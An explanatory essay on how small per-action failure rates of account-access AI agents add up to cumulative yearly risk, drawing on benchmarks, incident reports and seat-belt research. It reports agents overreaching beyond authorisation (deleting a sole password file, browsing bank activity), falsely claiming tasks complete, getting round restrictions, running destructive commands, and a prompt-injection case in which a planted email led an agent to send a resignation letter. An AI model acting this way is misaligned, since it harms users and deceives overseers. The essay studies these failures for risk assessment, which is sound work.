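# Per-action failure rates and cumulative risk in AI agents with account access

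## Agents with account access and two ways to count their failures

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by alternating between a language model, which produces text, and tools that act on something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a folder of files or a web browser. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system that takes in its surroundings, reasons about them with some autonomy and acts toward goals its user has specified. A chatbot can draft a reply to an email for a person to send, while an agent with account access can send the reply itself.

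An agent gets access to an account through a credential. The user signs in to the mail service and approves a token, a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password, and the agent's software attaches that token to its requests. Some tokens grant only narrow access. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, who ran agents with their own email accounts in a laboratory for two weeks in February 2026, give the example of a token that only lets an agent read a Google Calendar. Other tokens are very broad. The essay *Agentic Email* (2026) describes people whose agents read every message, ignore some, draft answers to others for approval, send some replies without approval, and accept or decline meetings. Many services also send password resets by email, as the essay points out, so a mailbox token may open accounts that the user never meant to connect.

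An action is one operation that an agent carries out through a tool, such as searching, sending an email or deleting a file. The number of actions an agent takes before a person checks on it varies a great deal, depending on how someone has set the agent up. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 documented incidents, argue that this number largely determines what a user can see, stop or undo when something goes wrong. The number is growing. In an update of 22 October 2026 to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its Claude apps, on several paid plans, would by default have an automated check review actions instead of asking the user to approve each one.

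### One request, step by step

Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the standard loop for agents with email, contacts and calendar tools. The model receives standing instructions and the user's request. It outputs a tool call, which contains a tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs either another call or a closing message to the user.

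Suppose a user asks the agent to find Maria's email about the budget meeting, tell her that Thursday at ten works, and put the meeting in the calendar.

1. The model outputs a search for "budget meeting". There may be two Marias, or two meetings, and nothing in the request tells them apart.
2. A second call opens the message. Its text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request, so anything a stranger wrote there now sits beside the user's own words.
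3. A third call sends the reply. The mail tool has no way of knowing whether the address or the day is right. It sends whatever the arguments contain.
4. The reply goes out, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent receives a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with this case: an agent that simply retries will send Maria the same message twice. The proposed remedy is to check first whether the original attempt worked.
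5. A further call creates the calendar entry. If it also invites everybody on the email thread, the agent has done something nobody asked for.
6. The model outputs its closing message, which may be false. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them.

Without the retry, one small request takes four actions (search, open, send and schedule). An agent can also fail to stop when it should. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate", it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when the task was finished. After several days of rewording the instruction, they restricted the agent to unread mail.

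### The agent's own failures, and other people's

The repeated replies are an example of a mistake, because the user wanted answers sent and the agent did the job badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes an honest mistake as one in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect. A case adapted from the company's incident log comes close to this. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

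Overreach is an action that the user neither asked for nor authorised, with no attacker involved. It can happen even when the agent understands the goal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an operation as overreach if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. In their main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. The agent deletes the junk, but it also deletes an old file holding the only copy of a set of production passwords. It would still pass a test that checked only whether it completed the task.

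Overreach by an agent with mailbox access tends to look like helpfulness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) put participants in charge of an agent for a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the 18 actions in the script, 7 were overreach. In one, the agent phoned the airport when no task required it. In another, it looked through the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Reading the bank activity changes nothing, but it is still a failure if the user never agreed to it.

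In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the agent follows them as if the user had written them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's own automated attacker found in testing. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI then used the attack to harden the product.

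Anthropic's list of causes also includes a model that pursues a goal of its own, though the company wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. Such a case would count here as the agent's own failure, since no outsider causes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports occasional attempts to get around restrictions and attributes them to the model pursuing the user's task.

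The division matters for counting because mistakes and overreach increase with how much the agent does, while injections increase with the number of hostile messages that reach it, which the user does not control.

### Why a request can succeed today and fail tomorrow

A language model generates text piece by piece. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the ones after it. For example, a small change in the wording of a search can return a different email, which then affects the rest of the run.

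Yagubyan isolated this effect by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. Six models ran 19 tasks ten times each, and 77.1% of the 1,140 runs were correct. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87, where 1 is identical) but filled in the arguments less consistently (0.69). Differences in arguments, such as a search phrased another way, were largely harmless, but variation in the sequence of tools was associated with failure. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when the sequence was stable, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Vague requests such as "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" produced the most variation.

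The models in that test, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so 77.1% should not be read as a current figure. Newer models still vary from run to run, however. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), published in August, ran 12 more recent models three times each on 73 aircraft emergency procedures. In 30.6% of the 876 pairings of model and task, the same model both succeeded and failed. When a model left out a required step, it had often carried it out in another run of the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports a 22.5% share of mixed results on Toolathlon, a test of general tool use. Aircraft emergencies are very different from email tasks, so these shares do not carry over, but they make it hard to treat one good run as proof that an agent can do a job dependably.

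Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate hides part of this. They score the consistency of each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and average over tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time on a hundred tasks. The first always fails the same ten tasks and no others, so its consistency is 1, and its user can learn not to give it those ten. The second fails every task one time in ten, so its consistency is 0.64. Its user can't avoid the failures by withholding particular tasks, and can learn little about the next run from a successful trial.

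### Rates, exposure and the total

The per-action failure rate, $p$, is the probability that a single action of a given kind, under given conditions, causes an unwanted result. Mislabeling an email and wrongly emptying an archive should have separate rates, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise measure how often violations happen separately from how severe they are. The conditions also need to be specified because they can matter as much as the agent does. When Qu and colleagues removed from their requests a paragraph stating what the agent had permission to do, the share of Claude Code runs with overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

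Exposure, $n$, is the number of occasions on which a failure could happen in a stated period, for one user or for all users. If a person makes ten requests like the one about Maria on each of 250 working days, that is 2,500 requests and 10,000 agent actions in a year. Agents that run in the background add occasions that nobody individually requested. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, by default wakes its agent every 30 minutes, or 17,520 times a year, to check whether anything needs attention.

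The expected number of failures is the average number over the whole exposure, which is $np$ when the failure rate per action, $p$, is constant over $n$ actions. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one failure over the same exposure, which is $1-(1-p)^n$ if the actions are independent and share the same $p$. With 10,000 actions and a failure rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 1 and the cumulative risk is about 63%. The figures differ because some users would have two or three failures in the year while others would have none.

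### What "1% failure" refers to

Published failure rates come with different denominators, and the same percentage can describe an unusable agent or an excellent one. For the user with 2,500 requests and 10,000 actions a year:

| 1% of what | What it means over the year |
|---|---|
| Actions | 100 failed actions expected |
| Tasks (whole requests) | 25 requests with a failure somewhere in them |
| Attack attempts | One successful attack expected per 100 attempts; none if nobody attacks |
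| Test scenarios | No yearly figure: one test situation in 100 gave way at least once, in however many attempts the testers allowed |
| Users per year | One such user in 100 has any failure at all, which requires a per-action rate of about one in a million |

Between 1% of actions and 1% of users per year lies a factor of roughly ten thousand.

Qu and colleagues count failures by run. A run fails if it contains at least one out-of-scope action, so deleting one file counts the same as deleting ten. Across four coding agents and several models, the failure rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The test situations were designed to tempt agents to overreach, unlike most ordinary requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 attempted to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long task contains many, so the share of tasks affected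 could be much higher.

Some failure rates cover only preselected sessions. Anthropic compared automatic and manual approval in sessions that a safety system had already flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of sessions under the automated check and 6.3% of manually approved ones. These sessions had been flagged, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary session goes wrong.

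Prompt injection failures can look very different when counted by attempt than when counted by scenario. Anthropic's system card reports both. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode, without additional safeguards. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and they were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). In a parallel test where the model operated a computer through its screen, a similar share of attempts succeeded (0.54%), but all the successes came in one of 14 scenarios. The two counts can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, a safeguard that scans incoming content, the share of successful attempts in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic expects real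 attackers to have far fewer tries and far less knowledge of their target than the attackers in these tests.

If one in 10,000 of an agent's replies goes badly wrong, a user who looks at a single draft can reasonably let the agent send it. But if the agent sends 10,000 such replies over a year, it will more likely than not send at least one that goes badly wrong. The per-action failure rate is enough to decide whether to allow a single reply, but deciding whether to let the agent send replies unattended all year also requires knowing how many it will send. It can be right to refuse that permission even when any single reply is plainly safe enough to allow.

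## How small risks add up over repeated actions

An agent that takes 50 actions a day, every day, takes 18,250 actions a year. If each action has a 0.1% chance of failing, the user will see no failures on most days, or even in most weeks. Over a year, though, the agent will almost certainly fail at least once, with an average of about 18 failures.

### The chance of at least one failure

The easiest way to calculate the chance of at least one failure is to work out the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract it from 1. This requires calculating only one case, in which every action succeeds, instead of adding up the many possible combinations of failures.

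Picture 1,000 users whose agents each take a single action. On average, 999 of them come through with a clean record. The second action can only spoil the records of those 999, and it spoils 0.1% of them, which leaves about 998. Every further action multiplies the number of clean records by 0.999. In general, an action goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent actions all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The cumulative risk is what remains:

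$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For one day of the example, $0.999^{50}$ is 0.951, so the chance of at least one failure is 4.9%.

Most people are poor at estimating cumulative risk without a calculator. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* gives the example of two drugs, one with a 1% yearly risk of a harmful side effect and the other with a 3% yearly risk. The difference looks negligible, but over ten years the risks grow to 10% and 26%. In two experiments, people's estimates improved when the wording of the problem helped them focus on the right subset of cases. Switching from percentages to counts of people made no reliable difference. For an agent, the right subset is the users for whom it has not yet failed, because only they can experience a first failure.

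At a failure rate of 0.1%, the risk builds up like this:

| Period | Actions | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| One week | 350 | 29.5% | 0.35 |
| About two weeks | 693 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 77.7% | 1.5 |
| One year | 18,250 | over 99.99999% | 18.25 |

There is a simpler version of the formula for small failure rates. The natural logarithm of $1-p$ is $-p-p^2/2-\dots$, and when $p$ is small everything after the first term is tiny. So $(1-p)^n$ is very close to $e^{-np}$, and

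$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For one day at a 0.1% failure rate per action, the exact formula gives 4.879% and the approximation gives 4.877%. The approximation is always slightly low, and it gets worse as $p$ grows. For ten actions that each fail 10% of the time, it gives 63% instead of 65%.

The approximation is useful mainly because it shows that cumulative risk depends only on the product $np$. Fifty actions at one in 1,000 carry practically the same risk as 50,000 actions at one in a million. It also shows that a failure becomes more likely than not when $np$ reaches 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). At a rate of one in 1,000, that takes 693 actions. At one in a million, it takes about 693,000, or 38 years at 50 actions a day.

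### Expected failures

A common shortcut estimates the chance of a failure by multiplying the rate by the number of actions. This works when the product is small. At one in a million, $np$ for the year is 0.01825, and the yearly chance of a failure is 1.8%. The shortcut increasingly overstates the chance as the product approaches 1, and for the full year at one in 1,000 it would give an impossible 1,825%.

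Multiplying the per-action failure rate by the number of actions gives the expected number of failures, not the chance of at least one. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) works out the difference for a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over 50 years, the house has a 60% chance of no flood, 31% of one, 8% of two and 1% of three or more. The expected number of floods is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is about 40%.

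For the agent, these are the yearly figures at different rates:

| Failure rate per action | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.25 | over 99.99999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.018 | 1.8% |

At the top of the table, the chance of at least one failure is too close to 100% to be informative. If a provider halves a failure rate of one in 1,000, the yearly chance of a failure stays above 99.9%, but the user deals with about nine failures a year instead of 18. At the bottom of the table, the chance of at least one failure and the expected number of failures are nearly equal.

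### What the formula assumes

The cumulative formula assumes independence, meaning that a failure on one action doesn't change the chance of failure on any other. This assumption lets us calculate the chance of a year without failures as $0.999^{18{,}250}$. Real failures tend to cluster. For the same expected number of failures, $np$, clustering usually makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives, but bad years then have more failures.

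The expected number of failures in $n$ actions, each with failure probability $p$, is $np$, even if the failures aren't independent. If each action counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, its average count is $p$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the actions are related, so the average total is $np$. If a single fault makes all 50 of a day's actions fail together, that changes how the failures are spread over the year but not their average number, provided that $p$ already accounts for such faults.

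$np$ is also an upper limit on the cumulative risk. Each year with any failures adds at least one to the total, so the average number of failures per year can't be smaller than the share of years that contain any. If $np$ is 0.01, the chance of a failure in a year is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is false for most agents. The rate varies by task, since a one-line reply is easier than sorting ten years of archived mail, and it may change when the provider replaces the model. This is a much smaller problem than dependence between actions. If the actions are independent and have different known rates $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the chance that all of them go well is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots$. For small rates this is close to $e^{-(p_1+p_2+\dots)}$, which depends only on the sum of the rates, so using the average rate for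 every action gives nearly the right answer. The estimate does go wrong if it uses last year's average after the agent's work has changed.

### Several kinds of action

The same reasoning gives the total for a mixture of actions. For each kind, multiply the number of actions by its own failure rate, then add the results:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \approx 1-e^{-(n_1p_1+n_2p_2+\dots)}$$

The sum only makes sense if "failure" means something comparable throughout, such as losing or exposing something that matters to the user. Here is one way to divide the 50 daily actions, with rates invented for illustration:

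| Kind of action | Per day | Per year ($n$) | Failure rate ($p$) | $np$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading | 35 | 12,775 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00128 |
| Labelling and filing | 10 | 3,650 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00365 |
| Sending | 4 | 1,460 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01460 |
| Deleting | 1 | 365 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03650 |
| All actions | 50 | 18,250 | | 0.05603 |

The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5.4%. Deleting accounts for 2% of actions but 65% of expected failures, while searching and reading account for 70% of actions and about 2% of expected failures. If the user takes over the deleting, the yearly chance falls to 1.9%, whereas halving the reading would barely change it.

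Suppose the user has the agent delete ten messages a day instead of one. The agent's failure rate for each type of action stays the same, and it takes only 59 actions a day instead of 50, but the yearly chance of a failure rises from 5.4% to 32%. The user could not have predicted this increase from the average failure rate for the original mix of actions alone, which was about three in a million.

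### Working back from a yearly limit

Often the question runs the other way. Someone has decided how much yearly risk, $R$, is acceptable (how to choose that limit is a separate matter) and wants to know how reliable each action has to be. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-(1-R)^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-R)}{n}$$

To keep the cumulative risk over 18,250 actions within a 1% limit, $p$ can be at most $-\ln(0.99)/18{,}250$, which is about 5.5 in 10 million, or one failure in 1.8 million actions. When the limit is this low, dividing it by the number of actions gives almost the same answer. That simpler calculation keeps the risk within the limit even when failures are connected, because the cumulative risk can't exceed $np$.

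Even with a looser limit on yearly risk, the agent must have a low failure rate. A user who accepts a 10% chance of a failure during the year still needs a rate of about one in 173,000 actions. A 50% chance of getting through the year without a failure requires a rate of about one in 26,000, which is 26 times lower than that of the agent that gets 999 actions in 1,000 right.

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of actions an agent can take before it reaches a given cumulative risk. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, an agent reaches 1% after about 1,005 actions, or 20 days at 50 actions a day. If nobody can make the agent more reliable, the remaining way to stay within the limit is to have it take fewer of the actions that can cause failures.

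### One user and a million users

Suppose a company runs the same agent for a million users and has reduced each user's yearly risk of a failure to 1%. It should still expect failures to affect about 10,000 users over the year, or about 27 a day.

Both are correct descriptions of the same agent, and they lead to different decisions. Say the agent saves its user an hour a week, and a failure costs a working day to put right. The 1% risk then costs the user about five minutes a year on average, in return for 52 hours saved. It would be odd for that user to spend much effort on reducing the risk further. (If the failure could expose somebody's medical records, the same 1% might be far too high.)

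The provider has to assume that failures will happen. It needs staff to answer the 27 people a day and a way to recover their mail. It can also justify work that no single user would pay for. If an engineer spends a year on a change that halves the failure rate, about 5,000 fewer people a year experience a failure, but each user's own risk only falls from 1% to 0.5%.

A safeguard that takes up each user's time is no more worthwhile for a million users than for one. If a confirmation prompt takes an hour of each user's time per year, a million users lose a million hours to it, and the benefit grows by the same factor. A large number of users gives the provider an advantage with safeguards that it pays for once and that protect everyone.

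The same split appeared earlier in road safety. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that, counting each person's journey separately, one car journey in 3.5 million ended in a death. Americans made about 163 billion such journeys a year, which implies roughly 47,000 deaths. A safety official could therefore be certain that more belt use would save many lives, even though a motorist could be nearly certain that wearing a belt on today's trip would make no difference. The psychologists accepted that each side had some justification for believing its own analysis.

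### Risk per trip and risk per lifetime

Most motorists at the time knew that seat belts worked and still didn't wear them. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people were judging the risk one trip at a time, and that experience reinforced the habit. On every safe trip, a driver who skips the belt avoids the bother of wearing it and loses nothing. People who use agents learn in much the same way. At a failure rate of one in a million per action, about 98 users in 100 get through the year without a failure, and to nearly all of them, checking the agent's work will have seemed a waste of time.

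In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants responded more strongly to the probability of a loss than to its size. They played a farm management game in which they could insure against five hazards, each with the same expected loss and a $500 premium. Seventy-three percent insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

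The seat-belt researchers used the accumulation formula to restate the risk over a lifetime. A person who makes 800 car trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 trips. If accidents happen randomly and independently, with one death per 3.5 million trips and one disabling injury per 100,000, that person's lifetime chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. A disabling injury is any injury whose effects last beyond the day of the accident.

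They then recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to read the probabilities for either a single trip or 40,000 trips. Before reading them, the two groups did not differ in how often they wore belts or how effective they thought belts were. Afterwards, 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41) expected the information to change their belt use, while 39% of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

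These differences are large, but some of the effect may come from the arguments that the groups read alongside the numbers. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and the researchers warned that a better attitude might not last through many more safe trips.

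Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, put the idea to a more stringent test by observing whether people wore seat belts. They randomly assigned 285 young drivers to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard messages styled as television or radio spots, which explained that one person in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. The other three got a seat belt film without lifetime figures, a film about drunk driving, or no message. An observer posing as a parking attendant secretly recorded whether the drivers were wearing belts as they arrived and left, on the first day and a month later.

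In the four groups that received the lifetime message in a single session, 87% of drivers correctly recalled the one-in-three figure. A fifth group, which also had to phone in and listen to the message 16 more times during the month, reported the largest increase in belt use. But the attendant's notes did not show that the message worked. Observed belt use rose from 14.4% to 28.5% overall, and it rose most in the group that got no message, from 5.9% to 30.3%. Schwalm and Slovic suggested that the drivers may have worked out what the attendant was doing, or that answering questions about accidents had been enough to make them think. Either would explain the increase without any effect from the lifetime figures.

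*Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985) quotes Slovic calling the seat-belt messages "one more flop" and reports that he had come to support laws making belts compulsory. The article also says that belt use did not increase, but the 1982 figures show that it did. The researchers could not attribute the increase to the messages.

Choices involving money provide better evidence. In the first of six experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, participants started each round with $95 and chose between paying 45 cents and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half saw the risk described as 1% per play, and the other half saw the same risk described as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. Nobody read an argument for either choice. A lottery selected one in every hundred participants to be paid according to their decisions. In the first round, about 58% of those who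 saw the 1% figure chose to pay, and the share was 11.7 percentage points higher among those who saw the 26% figure.

The gap was 15.2 points when the researchers presented the same choice as flood insurance. It was only 5.7 points among people who lived in flood-prone areas, perhaps because 72% of them bought the insurance even when they saw the yearly figure. The effect generally lasted through 15 rounds in which participants saw each result, which eases the worry that safe experience wears it away. In the flood-prone group, however, it disappeared in the round right after a flood.

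The 45-cent payment equalled the average loss, so neither choice was a mistake. The experiments show that a cumulative figure makes people more cautious, but not that it makes them decide better. People choosing an agent's permissions would probably react in a similar way, though seat belts and flood insurance are quite different from email.

Whoever picks the period for measuring risk can also influence the decision. An agent that takes 50 actions a day, with a failure rate of one in a million per action, has a 0.005% chance of failing in a day, 1.8% in a year and 17% in ten years. All three figures are accurate, but a provider that wanted the risk to look small would quote the first. A fairer period is how long the permission will stand before anybody reviews it.

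## Measuring the failure rate, and what a run without failures shows

The calculations so far took the failure rate, $p$, as given, but in practice it has to be measured. The published evidence comes from prepared tests, users' reports of problems, and providers' logs, and hardly any of it gives a rate per action.

### A test built from real cases of overreach

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of overreach from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. They found the cases in online forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each case, they recorded the user's request, what would count as completing it, and the unauthorised action. In one case, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also uses the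 user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Zhang and colleagues varied the setting, stakes and source of pressure in the 44 cases to create 286 tasks in ten fields, including office work, travel and healthcare. The agents used simulated services that did not block the wrong action and always left a permitted way to finish. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, the software that runs the loop of model outputs and tool calls.

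Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The harness made a difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

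Not all of this is overreach in the sense used here, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text from an outsider. Removing them would probably raise the figure, because in 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection. Ordinary pressure might be a vague instruction, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about, or a colleague's remark that nobody would mind.

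Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This difference does not establish that asking prevents overstepping. The "user" was another model with a near-fixed script, and it always refused the wrong action, however often it was asked. Agents may also ask more in tasks where the limit is easier to spot. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent asked only after it had overstepped.

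### Why a pressure test does not give an everyday rate

All 286 tasks in the test derive from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, so 19.2% is the chance of overreach in situations of that kind. The test doesn't measure how often those situations come up. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them, but this would be true only if ordinary requests resembled the test tasks.

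Let $q$ be the share of a user's requests that put the agent under this sort of pressure, $r$ the failure rate on those requests, and $s$ the failure rate on all the others. The everyday failure rate per request is then

$$qr+(1-q)s$$

The benchmark measures only $r$. Suppose a user makes 2,500 requests a year, $r$ is 19.2%, and $s$ is set to zero to ignore the other requests. If one request in 20 contains a serious temptation to overstep, the user can expect 24 cases of overreach in the year. If one in 1,000 does, the expected number is about 0.5, even though the agent and its benchmark score are the same. A user or a company could roughly estimate $q$ by reading a few hundred of its own past requests and counting the ones where an agent might plausibly have gone too far.

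Dividing the 19.2% by the number of actions in a run doesn't produce a per-action rate either. A run could last up to 35 turns, and an agent might spend most of them searching and reading and face only one situation where overstepping was tempting. More reading would add actions without adding another such situation, so this failure rate should be applied to the number of tempting situations.

Pressure tests are much better for comparing agents, since every agent faces the same tasks. They also reveal, within a few hundred runs, failures that might take years to appear in ordinary use. But the agent that does best under pressure may not have the fewest failures on routine requests.

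Errors in judging runs are a further problem when the true failure rate is low. Zhang and colleagues used a model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge whether each run contained overreach, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person counted the extra details as overreach, but the model didn't. Such disagreements matter little when the rate is around 19%. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs would report about 100 false failures for every real one.

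The judge also checked only for the actions on each task's list, so an agent that avoided those but did something else without permission still passed. This lowers the measured failure rate, while the choice of tasks raises it, and nobody has worked out how large either effect is.

### Counting reported incidents

Users' reports have an advantage over simulated tests because they come from real work, but they leave out most of the work that went well. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and models. With the help of a language model, they identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had departed from what its user expected, and sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 categories. In 15.4% of the failures the agent kept running without making progress, in 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction,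 and in 7.5% it took actions outside the scope of the task.

The last figure means that 15 of every 200 failures people described were of this kind. It doesn't give the chance that an agent will exceed the scope of its next task, because nobody counted the tasks. Dividing the 4,367 posts by the full 163,487 gives 2.7%, but that isn't a failure rate for agents either, because many posts are about something else and a person may write only one post about a year of daily use.

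The share of one type of failure can also fall while the number of those failures rises. If one month has 30 failures of that type out of 100 and a later month has 40 out of 200, the share falls from 30% to 20% but the number rises by a third. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of the total. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, which is plausible, but the number of these failures could still have risen.

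Mittal and colleagues say that the Reddit posts do not show how common each failure is. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of failures by how many users had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 users who read about it had experienced it. Only one of the 14 who read about an agent exposing private information had experienced that.

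That last result could mean such leaks are rare, or that people don't find out about them. Participants rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. With 14 to 17 people for each category, the survey is too small to give more than a rough order. Someone who has "experienced" a failure may have seen it once or every day.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports filed by users) about coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. The agent violated an instruction or constraint in 221 incidents and ran destructive commands, such as deleting code or data, in 134. Some incidents are in both groups.

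People are far more likely to report a deleted database than a badly named file, so we can't conclude that 60% of coding agents' failures are severe. Hasan and Biswas also found that over 65% of incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Those tasks may be especially risky, or they may be most of what people use the agents for.

To turn the 547 incidents into a failure rate, one would need to know how many actions the tools took over the same period and what share of failures users noticed and reported. The reported failures alone come to about one in 1,800 actions if the tools took a million actions, or one in 1.8 million if they took a billion. Some failures go unnoticed for months. In one of the incidents, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, and it chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a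 month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Until then, anyone counting failures would have recorded the task as a success.

Incident reports are still the best way to discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of AI-generated code, and none dealt with destructive commands.

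### Logs of real use

A provider that monitors its own service can count both failures and successes. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure reflects the actual mix of customers' work, so no one has to guess how often difficult situations arise. If each action took one completion, a user with 10,000 actions a year would see fewer than one such attempt on average.

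That figure is the closest any of these sources comes to an everyday rate per action, but it covers only one kind of failure. It would not count a reply sent to the wrong Maria, because the agent was not trying to get around anything. The figure is also an average over all the monitored work, so the rate may be higher or lower for an agent that mostly sorts mail. To measure its rate of wrongly sent emails, a company would have to define that failure, search its logs for it, and check by hand a sample of the emails that raised no alarm.

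### What a clean record proves

Most users know only that their agent has been working for a while without any failures that they have noticed. They can easily calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from that record.

The chance of a clean record over $n$ independent actions, $(1-p)^n$ or about $e^{-np}$, falls as the failure rate rises. By convention, statisticians often rule out values of $p$ that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

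$$e^{-np}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad np=-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$$

Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the rule of three: after $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$. For example, after 300 independent actions without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

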